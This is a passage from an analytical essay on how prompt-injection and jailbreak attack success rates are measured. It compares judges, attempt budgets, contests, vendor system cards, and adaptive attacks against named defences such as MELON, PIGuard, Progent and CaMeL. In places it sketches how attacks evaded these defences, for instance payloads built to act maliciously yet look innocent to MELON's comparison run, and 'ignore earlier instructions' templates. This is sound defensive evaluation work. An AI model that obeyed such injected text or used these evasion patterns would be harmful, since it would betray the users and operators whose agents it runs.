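ASR also depends on how templates are selected. Suppose one template works on half of the goals and another works on the other half. Picking the better template for each goal gives an ASR of 100%, while using the same template for every goal gives 50%. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, some papers use the name "Top-1" for the first calculation and others use it for the second.

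### When the judge makes mistakes

Even if two experiments set out to measure the same probability, an unreliable judge can distort the results. Let α be the true probability of success. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. With one attempt per goal,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

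Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the attack truly succeeds half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The figures they give imply these error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The judge's errors produce the whole 14-point gap. Reporting that the judge is "80% accurate" on both systems wouldn't reveal this, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

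If the TPR and FPR are the same in both conditions, the expected difference in ASR is

(TPR − FPR) × (α_B − α_A)

If a judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in both conditions, it would shrink a true 40-point difference to 32 points but keep its direction, and it wouldn't create a difference where there was none. Using the same payloads in both conditions makes equal error rates more plausible, although a defence can still change the style of the replies. When the attacker adapts, the payloads also change, and the judge may make more errors on one style than another.

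Suppose a defence truly lowers the ASR from 40% to 30%, and the judge's TPR is 90% throughout. Against the undefended agent, the attacks are blunt and the FPR is 5%. Against the defended agent, subtler attacks produce many half-compliant replies, and the FPR rises to 25%. The expected ASRs are

- undefended: 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 39%
- defended: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 44.5%

A useful defence now appears to do harm. If people check a sample of replies from each condition and estimate the error rates, the experimenter can solve the formula for α:

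α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the defended agent, this gives (0.445 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 30%, which is correct. Using a single pair of error rates pooled over both conditions would give the wrong figure.

This kind of reversal has happened with real judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older Anthropic models. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, respectively.

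Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight jailbreaks. They tested each jailbreak with 50 requests on three small open-weight models, so each judge scored 150 results per jailbreak. The first judge counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows written criteria and checks whether the reply is specific and convincing.

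One jailbreak translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase list, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3-30B. It ranked first among the eight jailbreaks under the phrase list and last under Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

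Always choosing the strictest judge wouldn't fix this, because none of the three is strictest in every case. The classifier scored DeepInception at 0%, while Qwen3-30B scored it at 37.3%. The judges may also use different definitions of success, in which case a disagreement doesn't mean that either is wrong. Qwen3-30B also wasn't independent of every attack it judged, since it generated the prompts for a persuasion-based jailbreak. It scored that jailbreak at 100% on Vicuna, while the classifier scored it at 18%.

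Multiple attempts make false positives much more damaging, since one mistake is enough to count a goal as achieved. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would, over 50 independent attempts, credit the attacker with

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

of the goals even if nothing had worked. A search that uses the judge's scores to choose its next payload could do worse still, because it favours whatever the judge accepts.

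Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. The ASR was 100% when judged by the phrase list, 80% by the classifier, 50% by Qwen3-30B and about 42% by the researchers' informal reading. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier, released by Huang and colleagues, in their own resampling experiment, so their figure of 0.83 is probably too high. Repeating a request still seems likely to work on this model, since even the informal estimate is far above the 0% that all three automated judges gave for a single attempt.

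The requests used as attack goals can be as misleading as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a well-known jailbreak comparison, which reported an ASR above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

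### Human and automated attempts

It is unclear whether an attempt by a person should count the same as an attempt by a program. People take longer to write a payload, but they may learn more from each failure. They also vary widely in skill, and in an open contest many submissions come from beginners or are repeats from the same person.

Nasr and colleagues ran such a contest on AgentDojo tasks, with more than 500 participants, and calculated the ASR as the share of all submissions that succeeded, rather than the share of goals achieved. For one version of GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request, 0.2% of submissions succeeded, but someone reached the goal, so the goal would count as a success in an ASR based on goals.

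The share of submissions that succeed can also mislead when comparing defences. Spotlighting is a defence that uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted data. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without it and 43.7% succeeded with it. This doesn't show that Spotlighting made the model more vulnerable, because the figures come from a single pairing of user task and attacker goal, and participants decided how often to submit. They also earned more points for shorter payloads, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to submit trimmed versions, and each success raised the ASR.

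For a fairer comparison, Nasr and colleagues took 29 scenarios that both the participants and an automated search had attacked, and counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded. The participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69% within 800 queries per scenario. But the search ran only once on each scenario, while up to several hundred people took part. The attempts formula also applies to people. If each of 100 people had an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them broke it.

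Individuals did about as well as the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one broke 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The difference between 75% and 69% is only about two scenarios, and picking the best of three people favors the humans. Their effort also varied from scenario to scenario. The comparison shows that a large group of people can find attacks that one run of this search misses, but not that a person is a better attacker than the program. Repeated runs of the search might have closed much of the gap with the group. Counting hours or money instead of attempts would help, but it would compare the resources that people and the search use.

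### What developers report

AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and known risks, and some now include ASRs for prompt injection. The best of these comparisons fix the number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results from one benchmark on which every model faced up to 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | ASR within 15 attempts |
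|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR and Opus 5's is 18 points at 15 attempts, but the two models would look nearly equal to someone who compared Sol's single-attempt ASR of 3.1% with Opus 5's 2.0%.

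A fair comparison of attack success rates between models depends on the source of the attacks as well as an equal number of attempts. A fixed set of payloads developed against one model may make the others look safer than they are.

The same model can have very different ASRs in different tests. The adaptive attacks in BrowseSafe++ succeeded against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at least three times as often as the attacks in this table, though the two models ranked in the same order. The two tests differ in their tasks, attacks, and number of attempts, so the higher rates can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

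Comparing successive system cards is risky for the same reason. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards failed on all 200 attempts. It also reports that an adaptive attacker using Gray Swan's Shade tool succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. These results would be evidence that Anthropic made the model more vulnerable only if the coding environment and the attacker were the same in both tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* provides much better evidence of a change between versions, describing a Gray Swan test on which the ASR within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

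The Opus 4.6 results also show why the setting and safeguards should be reported with the ASR. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have expected no attacks to succeed.

A result of zero needs the same details. Opus 5 had an ASR of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of independent scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05. That limit applies only to the kind of attack tested.

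Some statements in system cards are purely relative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states in its summary that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. This helps someone decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't give the level of risk. None of the results above covers the newer models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out in November.

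Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks that training against prompt injection has made these attacks much harder to carry out, but he still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. He also thinks that even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. If those attempts were independent and all used the same kind of attack, they would put its success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, with 95% confidence. That bound wouldn't apply to a new kind of attack, which could have a different success rate.

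## What do fixed payloads fail to show?

A fixed payload that hijacks an agent proves that the agent is vulnerable, but one that fails shows only that this particular text failed. A real attacker can send something else. For most published defences against prompt injection, the evidence is a near-zero attack success rate (ASR) on attacks written before the defence existed.

Researchers working on image classifiers made the same mistake earlier. As *AutoDojo* recounts, many defences against adversarial examples looked robust to fixed attacks until *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adapted attacks to those defences in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more in 2020. Training a classifier on a stored set of altered images didn't help much. According to Nasr and colleagues, training made classifiers truly robust only when developers kept generating new attacks against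 the model as it learned, and then only against similar attacks.

Researchers studying attacks on image models had standard algorithms that needed little computation and found strong attacks more reliably than any person could. Nobody has an equivalent for language models, so when a generic attack program finds nothing, the result is weaker evidence of safety for a language model than it was for an image model.

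### Twelve defences, with an attack chosen for each

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported ASRs near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search, whichever they thought most likely to work. They also ran the contest described earlier, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

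| Defence | What it does | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Search | ASR above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | ASR 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | ASR 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case tested |
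| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | Search | ASR 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect hostile text | Search | ASR above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | Search | ASR 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | Search | ASR 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

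AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported static attack success rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. But the contest participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

A fixed payload is unlikely to reveal a weakness in MELON, a defence that runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as an injection. It catches ordinary payloads because they request the same action in both runs. A search given no information about MELON still found some payloads that happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers included a description of the defence in the search, it produced payloads that requested the malicious action in general but told the agent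 to behave innocently when summarising. This raised the ASR from 76% to 95%.

These results can't be used to rank the defences because the tests differed. StruQ's test, for instance, counts an attack as successful if the model prints a set phrase, whereas MetaSecAlign's requires an agent to carry out a task. A higher ASR could come from an easier goal or a better-suited attack.

The results in the table also don't show how much each defence helped. PIGuard's 71% might be a large improvement or none at all, depending on how often the same search would succeed without it. A defence that made attacks ten times more expensive would still count as broken, because the researchers deliberately ignored the attacker's costs. That is sensible for testing whether a defence can be trusted against a well-funded attacker, but less useful for deciding whether the defence is worth installing.

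### Zeros that hide large differences

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, ran a fairer comparison between defences. They adapted the search from the October 2025 paper and used it against several defences on the same 61 AgentDojo cases, with the same number of queries. One of the defences was their own. Before each tool call, AttriGuard reruns the agent on a version of the outside data with the commands toned down, and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. These are the results on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

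| Defence | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR, 200 queries | Adaptive ASR, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0.0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0.0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

Three defences have a static ASR of zero, but their ASRs differ by up to 75 points when the attacker is allowed 200 queries. This is a floor effect, the problem noted earlier with payloads that nearly always fail.

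More static cases wouldn't have solved the problem. Across four fixed templates with 882 cases each, the average ASR was 0.26% with MELON, 0.54% with PromptArmor and 0.85% with PIGuard. These results would give a buyer reason to prefer MELON, which did worst under the adaptive attack. PIGuard's weakness wasn't hard to find, since half of the successful attacks on it within the 200-query limit needed fewer than five queries.

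AttriGuard's 6.6% deserves more caution than the other figures, because it comes from its developers and depends on an attack failing. The developers did describe the defence to the attacker and show it which calls were blocked, and raising the limit to 500 queries didn't help the attacker. All the successful attacks had the same goal of getting the agent to visit a particular website. An agent might reasonably do that to look up more information, so the payload didn't need to command it.

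Adaptive results can also understate vulnerability. The ASR against MetaSecAlign was 96% in the October 2025 tests but 24.6% here, on Llama-3.3-70B. Against PIGuard, it was 71% in the October tests, between 52% and 56% here within 200 queries, and 28.0% in *AutoDojo*, whose generator receives only each payload's success rate. The models, cases and budgets also differ, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the feedback. But each figure is a minimum for its own setting. Even the weakest of these searches raised the ASR against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on AutoDojo's GPT-4o-mini agent.

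### Revision or just more tries?

The fixed payloads in *BrowseSafe++* came from real attackers, and most were on live web pages that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The static figures therefore give a fair estimate of the danger from text already on the web, at least for the kinds of pages in the sample, but a poor estimate of the danger from an attacker who targets a particular agent.

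The adaptive figures are harder to interpret, because the generator had up to 64 attempts and the original injection had only one. The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives an upper limit on what resending the original 64 times would have achieved. If it succeeds on average with probability p, and the attempts are independent, resending it can't succeed on more than

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

of the tasks, and it would achieve less than that if some tasks are more vulnerable than others.

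| Target | Original injection, one try | After revision, up to 64 tries | Limit for resending the original 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |

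For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, repetition can't explain the increase. The GPT-5.5 estimate rests on only 5 successes in 1,024 tasks, but even at a true rate of 1.1%, near the top of the 95% interval, resending the same payload would raise the success rate to at most about 52%. For Sonnet 5, the extra tries could in principle account for the whole increase. To separate the effect of repetition from that of revision, the experiment would need another arm with 64 unrevised attempts.

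The same three models show another floor effect. The original injections succeeded on 5, 6 and 6 tasks, so the models look equally safe. With the revised injections, their attack success rates range from 65% to 95%.

The reversal between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 is different because the fixed injections did reveal a real gap, succeeding on 21 tasks with Sonnet 5 and 5 with GPT-5.5. An exact paired test gives a p-value below 0.003 no matter how those successes overlap. Sonnet 5 was more vulnerable to these fixed texts, even though GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable to an attacker who could revise them. This may be because a few tasks were easy to attack on Sonnet 5 and the rest were hard, whereas many tasks on GPT-5.5 needed only a better payload. The published rates aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

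Adapting the injections also showed which kind of harm each model was vulnerable to. Some attackers wanted only to change the agent's answer, while others wanted the agent to change something in an application. After revision, the ASR for application changes was 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, compared with 40.57% and 81.43% for answer changes. For the other five models, the ASR for application changes was between 59% and 91%. The original injections succeeded too rarely to show these differences clearly.

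### Payloads that newer models already resist

Static payloads lose their value as developers train new models to resist them. He, Zhu and colleagues ran four well-known templates against two undefended models:

| Template | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| Combines several older tricks | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| Poses as an important message from the user | 33.0% | 22.1% |
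| Poses as the user and specifies the tool calls | 32.9% | 18.8% |

The first two templates make Gemini look much safer than Llama, but the other two make it look less safe. The researchers suspect that the older wording has appeared so often in training data that recent commercial models have learned to resist it. They didn't test that explanation, but evaluators face the same problem whatever the cause. On Gemini, a defence tested with the first template could lower the ASR by at most 1.5 points, and an ASR near zero would mostly reflect the model's own resistance rather than the defence.

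This also weakens one of the paper's arguments. The paper observes that several defences do well on the older templates and badly on the newer ones, and concludes that the defences generalise poorly. On Gemini, the ASR with the detector Data Sentinel rose from 1.1% on the first template to 26.1% on the third, but it rose similarly with no defence, from 1.5% to 33.0%. The Llama results are better evidence for the conclusion, because Data Sentinel lowered the ASR by about two thirds on the second template, from 9.6% to 3.2%, but only from 22.1% to 20.0% on the third.

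Better static payloads are enough to fix this problem, without an adaptive attack. An evaluator can first check that a payload often succeeds on the undefended model. This shows whether the defence has anything to stop, but not whether a different payload would get past it.

### Defences that recognise the test

A defence can also succeed in a test by detecting a feature of the payloads that attackers don't need. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* placed pop-ups on copies of ordinary websites. The pop-ups looked like sign-in notices or security checks, and only the page's code revealed that the button led to an attacker. Several defences had cut the ASR almost to zero in an older test whose pop-ups openly stated the malicious task. On the new pages, WARD-2B, a detector trained to spot hostile web content, let the attack through in about 90% of runs.

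The researchers then trained WARD-2B further on their own attack pages. Its ASR fell to 0% both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. But the detector had largely learned to flag pop-ups. When the researchers replaced the malicious notices with legitimate ones, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agents and to 76.7% for the agents that also receive the list. An evaluation that reported only the ASR on the fixed attack pages would have missed these false alarms and made the defence look perfect.

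SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots, had the lowest ASR on the fixed pages, but largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check that flags images with low complexity, and most pages fell below the threshold because their screenshots had plain borders. When the adaptive attacker could change the background as well as the words, SnapGuard's ASR on screenshot-only agents rose from 24.3% to 78.3%. The best defence was then one that adds examples of cautious behaviour to the prompt, with an ASR of 69.8%.

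These adaptive results are less affected by retries than those in BrowseSafe++. The attacker had up to ten rounds to choose a page, but the researchers then tested that page in three new runs, so a page that had worked once by luck would usually fail some of them.

Adaptation made the defences' ASRs much more similar. On agents that receive the page's elements as well as screenshots, ASRs ranged from 15.9% to 93.7% with fixed pages and from 74.1% to 97.4% with adapted ones. On screenshot-only agents, the range shrank from 74 points to 30. A few defences account for most of the narrowing, since fixed pages already succeeded at least 87% of the time in 16 of the 21 combinations of agent and defence. In those 16, a well-written static payload was enough to show that the defence didn't work.

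Success rates this high can hide differences too. Two defences with ASRs of 95% may differ greatly in how many attempts an attacker needs. An evaluator can show this by reporting the ASR at several attempt budgets.

### Defences that ignore the wording

The defences discussed so far all depend on how the model or a detector reacts to the payload, so an attacker can look for wording that produces a different reaction. Other defences put a program between the agent and its tools. The program checks each proposed action against a policy and refuses a forbidden transfer, however persuasive the email that prompted it.

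An attack on such a system succeeds only if the agent attempts the action and the policy allows it. If the policy is set before the agent reads the payload, and the check depends only on the action, rewriting the payload can't get a forbidden action through. For goals that require a forbidden action, y(i, 1, p) is 0 for every payload p. Static and adaptive attacks then give the same result, so the case against static testing is much weaker here.

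The limited evidence so far fits this reasoning. Progent is a system of rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Averaged over three runs, Progent lowered the ASR of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack designed against Progent reached only 2.6%.

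A real attacker could keep using the old templates, so that last figure doesn't mean adapting made the attacker worse. Narisetty and colleagues call their result a small data point from a weak model and a single adaptive template, and leave optimised attacks for later work.

*guardscope* (2026) describes this test as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, but *AutoDojo* had also run one on Progent. *AutoDojo*'s search is better evidence because it could revise payloads after seeing which ones succeeded. Five defences had kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent, and only Progent also withstood *AutoDojo*'s search.

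The injection's wording can matter again if a language model helps choose the policy, because even a strict program can enforce a bad policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested agents under policies that were already in place when the injection arrived, and adaptive attacks had an ASR of 0%. When language models selected the policies, adaptive attacks succeeded in around 10% of the banking scenarios, more often than static ones did, but their ASR stayed at 0% on the other three AgentDojo suites.

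CaMeL, another defence that restricts actions, plans the agent's tool calls before reading any outside data and tracks where each piece of data came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy check off and on. With the check off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5, so planning ahead wasn't enough to stop them. With it on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. He, Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where CaMeL had a static ASR of 0% but lowered the share of ordinary tasks solved from 57.6% to 38.0%.

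Some attacks remain because the user has allowed them. If a user asks an agent to read a file and do whatever it says, an attacker who can edit the file doesn't need to trick anyone. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems all had trouble with the same few cases, including a payment that a document tells the agent to make, and takes this to be a limit of data-flow tracking. He, Zhu and colleagues removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 cases before testing AttriGuard, either because the user had handed the decision to untrusted content or because the attacker wanted only a change of text. *AutoDojo* found much higher attack success rates on tasks in which the user names no action and defers to the content.

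The important question about a policy-based defence is which harmful actions the policy allows, so an evaluator would learn more by varying the user's task and the attacker's goal than by rewording the same payload hundreds of times. The evaluator can test much of this with a set of fixed payloads, provided that the payloads get the undefended agent to attempt each action.

### An output filter that scored zero

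*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for checks outside the model. The researchers put three secrets in a system prompt, and an adaptive attacker tried to extract them through direct prompt injection. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the best and revised them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and target.

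Defences that relied on instructions to the model looked fairly strong at first. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst leak in the first 25 rounds scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the attacker's score jumped to 0.95 in round 277. Plain rules against revealing credentials lasted 49 rounds. Each of these longer tests was a single campaign, so luck may have affected which defence failed first, but even an adaptive test would have been misleading if it had stopped after 25 rounds.

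Only the configurations with an output filter, a program that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, had no recorded leaks. Those configurations, with the filter alone or combined with the other defences, also had none in 15,000 further attacks. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code has to enforce security because the model can't protect itself.

The zero is much weaker evidence than it seems. Like the filter, the scoring program looked for exact pieces of the system prompt: the secrets, the bot's name, or a run of at least seven words. The filter had already blocked replies with such text, so the attacker could hardly have scored a point however many messages it sent. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrased or encoded secrets could escape both programs. The attacker had no reason to look for such leaks, because the score guiding its search didn't count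 them.

Their results also suggest that the weaker defences were more effective in combination than the main conclusion implies. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. Revealing one secret scored 0.30, so the scorer recorded no exposed secret in that test. A convincing test of the filter would need a scorer that can detect encoded secrets and an attacker that is rewarded for producing them. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

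## Can attacks found by adaptive search be frozen and reused as fixed payloads?

Handwritten templates are often too weak to show a difference between two systems, and searching separately against each system makes the cause of a difference hard to identify. A common compromise is to search adaptively once, store the payloads that succeed, and replay them unchanged in every condition. These payloads are usually much stronger than a template.

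Replaying stored attacks still measures a fixed-payload effect, because the attacker can't respond to the new condition. It therefore gives results for only one row of the two-by-two example given earlier. Those results also depend on where the payloads came from. Attacks found by probing one model tend to work unusually well on that model, and some are in the set only because they happened to succeed once.

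### Attacks developed on some tasks and tried on others

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested stored attacks on AgentDojo in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks well. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace environment, then tried them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack had an ASR of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

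Testing on held-out tasks rules out that the attacks worked only because their writers had fitted them to particular tasks. The attacks may still be fitted to Sonnet, because every test used that model. So replaying them on a different model and finding an ASR of 40% wouldn't show that the other model was safer than Sonnet.

Stored attacks are also easy to repeat. On five attacker goals, CAISI found that the average ASR rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others, as in Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5.

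### A contest with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger search, a public contest run by Gray Swan called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. In it, 464 people attacked 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final reply with no hint of it. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

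The organisers tried to spread the effort evenly by hiding the models' names and giving each participant a different default model. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. But participants could switch models whenever they liked, and they made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 compared with 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences in ASR reflect the models, because ASR wasn't clearly related to the number of people attacking each model. That is only partly reassuring, because a headcount doesn't show how long the best attackers spent on each model.

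Replaying the same attacks on every model removes the inequality at the testing stage. Dziemian and colleagues froze up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on the original 13 models and two others. They skipped 230 of the attacks on models that can't read images. The ASR ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the contest by a wide margin, had an ASR of 45%, below Qwen3 VL and one of Amazon's Nova models.

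How well an attack transferred depended heavily on the model it came from. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the 276 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that attacks transferred from more robust models to less robust ones, but not the other way round.

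Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Differences between scenarios could also explain some of the pattern. The 44 successful attacks on Opus 4.5 came from only 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, and those scenarios may be easy to attack on any model. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenarios would help separate the two explanations. Participants could also reuse a successful attack on other models, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the transfer rates.

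The frozen attacks aren't independent of one another either. One participant wrote a group of 63 successful attacks with nearly the same wording, all presenting the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. They covered 21 scenarios and nine models. As with repeated runs of one test case, an analysis should resample whole groups of related attacks, or whole participants, instead of counting the 63 attacks as separate pieces of evidence.

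### How the source biases a comparison

Suppose that, out of 1,000 attack strings, 100 beat model A and 100 beat model B, and that whether a string beats A has no bearing on whether it beats B. The models are equally vulnerable. If an experimenter collects the 100 strings that beat A and replays them on both models, source bias will produce a measured ASR of 100% on A and about 10% on B.

The table shows the results that other ways of building the set would give, both in this case and in one where B is more robust and only 20 of the 1,000 strings succeed against it. Model C is a third model whose weaknesses are unrelated to those of A and B.

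| Strings in the frozen set | A, equal case | B, equal case | A, when B is more robust | B, when B is more robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that beat A | 100% | 10% | 100% | 2% |
| Those that beat C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| All that beat A or B | 53% | 53% | 85% | 17% |
| 20 that beat A and 20 that beat B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 51% |

Drawing the attacks from a third model, C, works best here because it recovers the true rates. This only works if C is as different from A as it is from B. If C is an earlier version of A, the bias will probably return.

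Pooling attacks from both targets inflates both ASRs, but it treats equally vulnerable models equally. When the models differ in vulnerability, the pool should come from equal search effort against each model rather than an equal number of payloads from each. Taking 20 strings from each source almost hides the fact that A is five times as vulnerable as B. Searching equally hard against each model and keeping everything that works preserves the five-to-one ratio (85% to 17%).

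Another remedy is to report the results for every source on every target, as Dziemian and colleagues do. Readers can then ignore the cells in which a model is tested on attacks found against itself. In the example where B is more robust, the remaining cells show the true rates: the strings that worked on A succeed 2% of the time on B, and those that worked on B succeed 10% of the time on A.

Language researchers met this problem before prompt injection became a concern. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four ordinary tests of language understanding and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model, repeating this with 18 different adversaries. The harder tests lowered all models' scores, but the adversary's fell most. Almost every model ranked lower on the tests built against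 it, and none ranked higher. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary itself to judge how hard a test is.

They also found that the surviving questions were disproportionately ones on which human annotators disagreed. Something similar could happen with frozen attacks, because a set that contains only recorded successes also includes the judge's false positives. Somebody should check a sample by hand before anyone reuses the set.

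The Arena's frozen set draws unevenly on its 13 sources, with 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's published ASR of 2.5% is about 67 successes. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 worked at least half the time when replayed on it, so they account for about 22 or more of those successes, roughly a third or more, despite being 1.6% of the set. If each source had equal weight, these attacks alone would give Opus 4.5 an ASR of at least 3.8%, which is higher than the published 2.5%.

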